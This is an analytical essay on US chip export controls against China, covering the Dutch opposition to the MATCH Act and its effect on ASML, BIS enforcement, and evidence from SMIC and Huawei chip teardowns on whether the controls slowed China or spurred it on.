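Accounts of the bill's reach differ. Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes controls on exports and servicing at designated Chinese facilities, specifically including DUV immersion machines. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma warned parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

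The Dutch technology site IO+ estimated in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. This is close to a worst case, because ASML's sales to China in 2025 were €9.52 billion, or 29% of its total, and it expected China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026.

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December and objected that it was unilateral and "extra-jurisdictional," Reuters reported. He also argued that existing agreements were enough to address concerns about advanced technology exports, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026). He planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). He then announced a direct appeal to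 Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supported the Dutch. He said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was "no leakage" from Europe's existing ones. The claim about leakage is compatible with the committee's figures, because the committee objects to sales that Dutch and Japanese law allowed.

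The dispute has also given Beijing an opening. Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit there on 25 November that his government was working to stop the bill, and he and his Chinese counterpart issued a joint declaration on the importance of consulting each other about export controls, Chen reports. In 2022, defenders of acting alone had worried that China would use long negotiations to divide the allies, but four years later American pressure was helping to divide them.

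Supporters have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. Dagblad010 reported on 2 December that a vote was due in mid-December and that the act was almost certain to pass if it stayed attached. But on 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the proposal was too broad and might be delayed until next year. Gallego still expected enough political support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

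### Can Washington enforce the rules?

The second condition in the CSIS report is a more capable government. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell describe Washington as arguably "under-equipped, under-resourced, and underinformed" about the chip industry. Officials relied on what companies reported and had little ability to analyze it themselves. The intelligence and defense agencies seemed to know much less than the private sector about how the industry operates globally. "A Seismic Shift" calls for the government to recruit more experts, form long-term partnerships with companies, and create new legal powers and institutions.

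The October 2022 controls depend partly on what a Chinese fab makes, so BIS has to know what happens inside a factory in another country and whether it changes after a machine arrives. It also has to recognize new companies acting for restricted ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP links two chip firms, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, to Huawei. BIS added them to the Entity List only in December 2024, when both were already among the top 30 customers in China of all five leading toolmakers.

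The committee's own investigation shows how much the government still depends on companies for information. It took eleven months and relied on figures from the five toolmakers, which the committee assumed were accurate.

Some gaps in enforcement come from policy rather than a lack of staff or knowledge. The committee obtained records of 262 applications by two toolmakers to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 149 of them, or 57%, and denied 27. The rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The approvals followed a lenient policy from 2020, under which BIS presumed denial only for equipment uniquely required to make chips at 10 nm or below. More staff might have decided the cases faster, but would not have changed the policy.

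Soon after the CSIS report came out, Congress raised BIS's annual budget by about a third, from $141 million in fiscal 2022 to $191 million in fiscal 2023, and then kept it there for two years. In October 2025, the committee still thought that BIS needed "dramatically expanded appropriations," better computer systems, more freedom in hiring and more people. It also wanted exporters to notify BIS about the machines they ship, inspect the fabs that use them and fit suitable machines with location trackers.

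A country-wide ban would be easier to enforce, because BIS would only need to know that a machine was going to China, not what the buyer planned to make with it. But it would need more help from the allies, since it would cover many more machines that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell.

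## Would the controls slow China or spur it on?

Even with every ally on board, the October 2022 controls would achieve little if China soon learned to make whatever it could no longer buy. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell discuss this possibility in their CSIS report, which puts three different claims side by side:

- The controls delay China, so it reaches a given capability later than it otherwise would have.
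- The controls fail to stop China, which reaches the capability anyway.
- The controls spur China on, so it gets there sooner.

A Chinese 7 nm chip is evidence that the controls failed to stop China from making one. It is weak evidence of whether they slowed China or spurred it on, because that depends on what Chinese firms would have done with free access to foreign machines. Nobody can observe that, but there is indirect evidence. A fab that opens late because a machine never arrived suggests a delay, as does a Chinese process that trails a foreign one whose engineers could buy any machine they wanted. Signs of a spur would be Chinese fabs switching to domestic tools they used to reject, or Chinese toolmakers beating targets set before the controls. The controls might also do both, slowing Chinese chipmaking in the 2020s and speeding up Chinese toolmaking in the 2030s.

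### Two sceptics with different forecasts

The most prominent sceptic in "A Seismic Shift" is ASML's Peter Wennink. In a 2021 interview, he said export controls would force China to strive for "real tech sovereignty." He predicted that in 15 years the Chinese would be able to do everything themselves and Western toolmakers would have lost their market there.

Tudor Brown, a former independent director of SMIC, thought the United States was naive to expect a lasting effect. He predicted a delay of "two to five years, not 10." A delay starting in October 2022 would end between October 2024 and October 2027.

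According to the report, Brown "concurs" with Wennink, but their forecasts differ. Wennink predicted that the controls would spur China on. He did not say how long China would have taken without them, so Chinese self-sufficiency in 2036 would not show that the controls had caused it. Brown accepted that the controls would delay China and disputed only the length of the delay. Many supporters of the controls would be happy with a five-year delay.

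Emily Weinstein, a research fellow at Georgetown University, took a view closer to Brown's in *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*, an interview with Nelson (2022). Weinstein expected delays and extra costs for Chinese AI, and thought the controls could become counterproductive over time if the United States kept acting alone. Weinstein saw only one company, the memory maker YMTC, at major risk of shutting down.

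### SMIC's 7 nm chips and the EUV assumption

The report's best evidence for the sceptics is SMIC's announcement that it was making 7 nm chips. Shivakumar and his coauthors called the claim unverified and added that SMIC could not buy EUV machines, which the industry supposedly needed at 7 nm.

The assumption about EUV was wrong. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, TSMC had used DUV machines for its early 7 nm production. It did this through multi-patterning, which splits a pattern too fine for one exposure into several coarser ones. SMIC used the same technique to make the 7 nm processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone that surprised Washington in 2023. Multi-patterning takes more steps than EUV, and each extra step adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

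SMIC was also shipping 7 nm chips by the summer of 2022, before the October controls. Those chips show the limits of the earlier ban on EUV machines, but they can't show that the October rules failed or spurred SMIC on.

The report's other two examples are Chinese toolmakers. AMEC was reportedly making etching machines good enough for TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron to test. SMEE was reportedly working on a DUV immersion lithography machine that could help make 5 nm chips. The AMEC example has held up better. Chinese toolmakers have since gained market share mainly outside lithography, while SMEE announced in 2023 that it would start delivering a machine for 28 nm chips, several generations behind 5 nm.

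### Why the report expected China to struggle

On the other side, the report cites a 2021 Boston Consulting Group estimate that a self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion. The House Select Committee on the CCP has counted about $173 billion in Chinese state funding since 2014. But the trillion-dollar figure is for making everything at home. China could do its rivals a lot of harm for much less, for example by replacing only the tools that Washington restricts.

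Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell doubt that money is the main obstacle. They argue that TSMC and Samsung owe their lead mainly to foreign know-how. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea bought tools and materials from abroad, and neither place built a large supplier industry of its own. The chipmakers learned by producing in high volume, and they still rely on engineers from mostly foreign-owned suppliers who work inside their fabs. Without that help, the report argues, even TSMC and Samsung would lose ground.

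This shows that buying from abroad is a good way to build a chip industry. It is weaker evidence that this is the only way, because Taiwan and South Korea never had to try another. A better argument for the report's view is how specialized the suppliers are. ASML can't make the optics for its machines and depends on a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT. ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long. To compete with ASML, a Chinese company would therefore also need a Chinese supplier of comparable optics.

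The warning about service engineers has not come true so far. Gregory Allen thought that SMIC's and YMTC's advanced fabs might have to slow or halt production without American support and spare parts. Both companies kept operating, and SMIC introduced better processes. However, they never lost all foreign help, because BIS licensed many sales to SMIC and the allies' rules were looser.

### A market without enough factories

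Allen agreed with critics that a ban on Nvidia's best chips would, by itself, give Chinese designers a market. His CSIS paper cites an estimate that Nvidia made 95% of AI chip sales in China. One reason was CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which customers can't stop using without solving many hard programming problems. Chinese designers needed customers in order to improve their chips, but their chips weren't good enough to win them.

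Allen's reply is that customers are not enough, because the October controls also restricted manufacturing.

The evidence from 2026 supports both halves of this argument. Chinese chip designers have the customers, but *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint than the designers' own ability.

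The shortage is good for SMIC. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that the company had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026, with its factories running at 93.7% of capacity and its profit nearly triple that of a year earlier. James argues that American sanctions gave SMIC a captive market for AI chips. Revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8% of it from China, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

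These profits can pay for new factories, so Allen's reply depends on how effective the restrictions on tools remain. But record revenue is not itself evidence of progress in advanced chips. When SMIC's co-chief executive explained the third-quarter results, he named power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. AI data centers need these too, but manufacturers can make them with older processes.

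### Did the controls change China's plans?

The House Select Committee on the CCP rejects the claim that controls would spur China on, because China was already trying to replace foreign tools. A 2015 roadmap for the "Made in China 2025" program called for domestic DUV immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The committee argues that steep new limits on tool sales would not change Beijing's high-priority goals, and that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can use.

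The 2015 targets weaken the claim that the controls would spur China on, since its ambition predates them by seven years. But the targets don't refute the claim, because the government wanted domestic tools for years while its chipmakers largely kept buying better ones from abroad. China met less than 8% of its need for chipmaking tools from domestic production in 2021, and its national chip funds had put only about 4% of their investments into toolmaking. One possible reason is that officials assumed they could always buy foreign machines.

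That assumption no longer held after the controls took effect. China's main state chip fund has since raised at least another $48 billion, with a particular focus on tools. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and their share of the world market rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. These gains are the best evidence that the controls spurred China on, although the period starts before October 2022 and includes the effects of earlier restrictions on Huawei and SMIC. Foreign companies still supplied 86% of the Chinese market a year after the controls began.

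Chip design software is a clearer case. Huawei can't use the leading American programs, so Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities have built their own. They had little reason to do this while they could buy from Synopsys and Cadence. The new programs don't yet match the full American product range, but Huawei has designed several phone processors without it.

### The authors' later assessments

*Balancing the Ledger*, a 2024 follow-up by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, cited evidence of real harm to Chinese companies. YMTC was laying off 10% of its workforce, and SMIC had warned that trouble getting key equipment could delay mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant by three to six months. The SMIC delay directly supports the claim that the controls would slow China, though it is short.

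In the new CSIS paper, the authors were nonetheless less confident about the policy than they had been in "A Seismic Shift." The 2022 report had said that "major obstacles" would make it difficult for China to catch up in the foreseeable future. The new paper called the idea that the United States and its allies could significantly slow China "a hypothesis—nothing more." It also took seriously the possibility that the controls would lead to truly Chinese innovation, partly because Chinese firms with state support can use slow, wasteful methods that would ruin an American company.

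But "A Seismic Shift" said there was "no way back" to the old supply chain, because the pandemic had exposed America's dependence on it and China no longer trusted the United States as a supplier.

*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a 2025 CSIS paper by the same authors, is more pessimistic still. It concludes that the controls "briefly set back" China and are at best a short-term palliative. Its main example is Huawei, which recovered from the 2019 American restrictions and returned with advanced chips of its own. The paper argues that China has already shown that export controls won't impede its ability to innovate in the long run.

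Huawei's recovery doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The same paper reports that Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making about 2 million chiplets (small chips combined into a larger processor) for its AI products. That was a failure of enforcement, and it suggests Huawei still needed a foreign fab. SMIC also used foreign machines to make chips for Huawei's phones. China had been buying equipment far beyond its expected needs even before October 2022, and bought more while the Dutch and Japanese rules were still pending. These stockpiles help explain why the controls failed to stop SMIC. They also mean some of the delay may come later, when the machines need parts or replacement.

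### How far SMIC had come by 2026

The most detailed evidence on SMIC's progress comes from Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026). Their team at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes with its most advanced process, N+3, and examined it under electron microscopes. For comparison, they also took apart a chip made with N6, an older process of the same class from TSMC, whose engineers could buy any machine they wanted.

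| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimeter | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Spacing of the finest wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Patterning of those wires | quadruple | double |
| EUV machines | no | yes |

SMIC has matched the older TSMC process in density, but its method is harder. To make the tiny fins that carry current through its transistors, SMIC apparently prints lines 128 nm apart, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. The remaining film forms twice as many lines, 64 nm apart. Repeating these steps, which is called quadruple patterning, gives lines 32 nm apart. SMIC also needs quadruple patterning for the chip's finest wires, while TSMC needs only double patterning.

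The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phone chips of three years earlier and is much less efficient than current rivals. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while an Apple core that uses 1 watt is 20% faster on one standard test. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's designs and some from SMIC's process.

Ahmad and Wagner conclude that China is still advancing but is not closing the gap with Intel, Samsung and TSMC. On this evidence, both the delay claim and the failure claim look right. Huawei's history also supports them. Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process until American rules cut it off in 2020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, a separate teardown of the Kirin 9030, found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. After more than five years, Huawei's best domestic process still falls short of what it used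 to buy. The rules aimed at Huawei caused that loss, and the later controls on tools have made it harder to make up.

Brown's forecast is therefore somewhat doubtful. If he meant that China would overcome the effects within five years, SMIC has until late 2027 to do so and still has no EUV machine. He may be right if he meant that China would reach each milestone two to five years late, but nobody knows when SMIC would have reached them with EUV.

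Huawei plans to get around the problem by stacking layers of transistors. Its roadmap reaches 295 million transistors per square millimeter in 2031, counting all the layers. Using the same method, Ahmad and Wagner calculate that a 2026 AMD processor could already reach 460 million.

SMIC is also licensing N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, on the government's instructions. If Hua Hong can make it work, controls on SMIC alone will matter less.

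### Huawei's AI chips

The October 2022 controls mainly targeted AI chips, and the delay there shows mostly in how many China can make. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 vary widely. The US government expected at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips, while press reports suggested the equivalent of 250,000 of the best model, the 910C. Another analysis estimated that Huawei would make 800,000 910Cs, thanks to a stockpile, but that production would fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if China remained short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside an AI processor.

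American companies expected to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Even the highest estimate for Huawei is about 6% of that number, and many of the American chips were two to four times as powerful as a 910C. The October 2022 controls can't be the only cause of this gap, because Washington also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024.

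AI chips may be difficult to make on N+3 because they are so large. A single defect can ruin a chip, so a bigger chip is more likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of chips the size of a Kirin 9030 work and that defects fall at random. A chip four times as large works only if all four of its quarters are free of defects, and the chance of that is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields for the same reason and concludes that N+3 won't be viable for data center AI chips.

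Huawei's plans are more ambitious. In another Global Times article, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, Ma (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. If Huawei ships it on time and in large numbers, TechInsights was probably too pessimistic about Chinese manufacturing in general, though not necessarily about N+3.

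Some supporters argue that the controls were never meant to stop China completely. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says their purpose was to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress (FDD 2025). That fits Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, and by that standard the controls look successful, given the figures on AI chips. But Allen wrote in 2022 that Washington was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm production line and YMTC's most advanced factories out of business, and neither has gone out of business.

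### Lithography and ASML's warning

China's progress in lithography has been slower. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV or EUV machine. A company linked to Huawei had reportedly built a DUV prototype, which SMIC was testing. China was about to miss the 2025 deadline it had set in 2015 for DUV immersion machines. This is evidence that the controls have not greatly sped up China's progress in lithography so far.

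ASML argues that tighter rules would change this. In October 2026, its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that Dassen thought it unrealistic to stop Chinese progress this way and said the bill could even lead China to illegally copy Western technology faster. He complained that the bill would restrict 11-year-old technology while China imports large numbers of 3 and 4 nm chips.

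ASML has an interest in saying this. It could lose most of its sales in China under the MATCH Act, so it would oppose the bill whether or not the bill helped Chinese competitors. But a successful Chinese rival would hurt ASML more than almost anyone, so it has good reason to watch for one.

Dassen's argument is also better than the record since 2022 might suggest. The existing controls let most Chinese fabs keep buying ASML's older machines, so they had little reason to risk their production on an unproven Chinese one. A ban would take away that choice. The committee may be right that Chinese toolmakers can't use more money, but they also need customers willing to put up with bad early machines and help improve them, and a ban would provide those.

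Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, told the Global Times that China's lithography machines would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Wennink's date for complete self-sufficiency, 2036, is ten years away. Chinese fabs are still buying from ASML, whose chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond.
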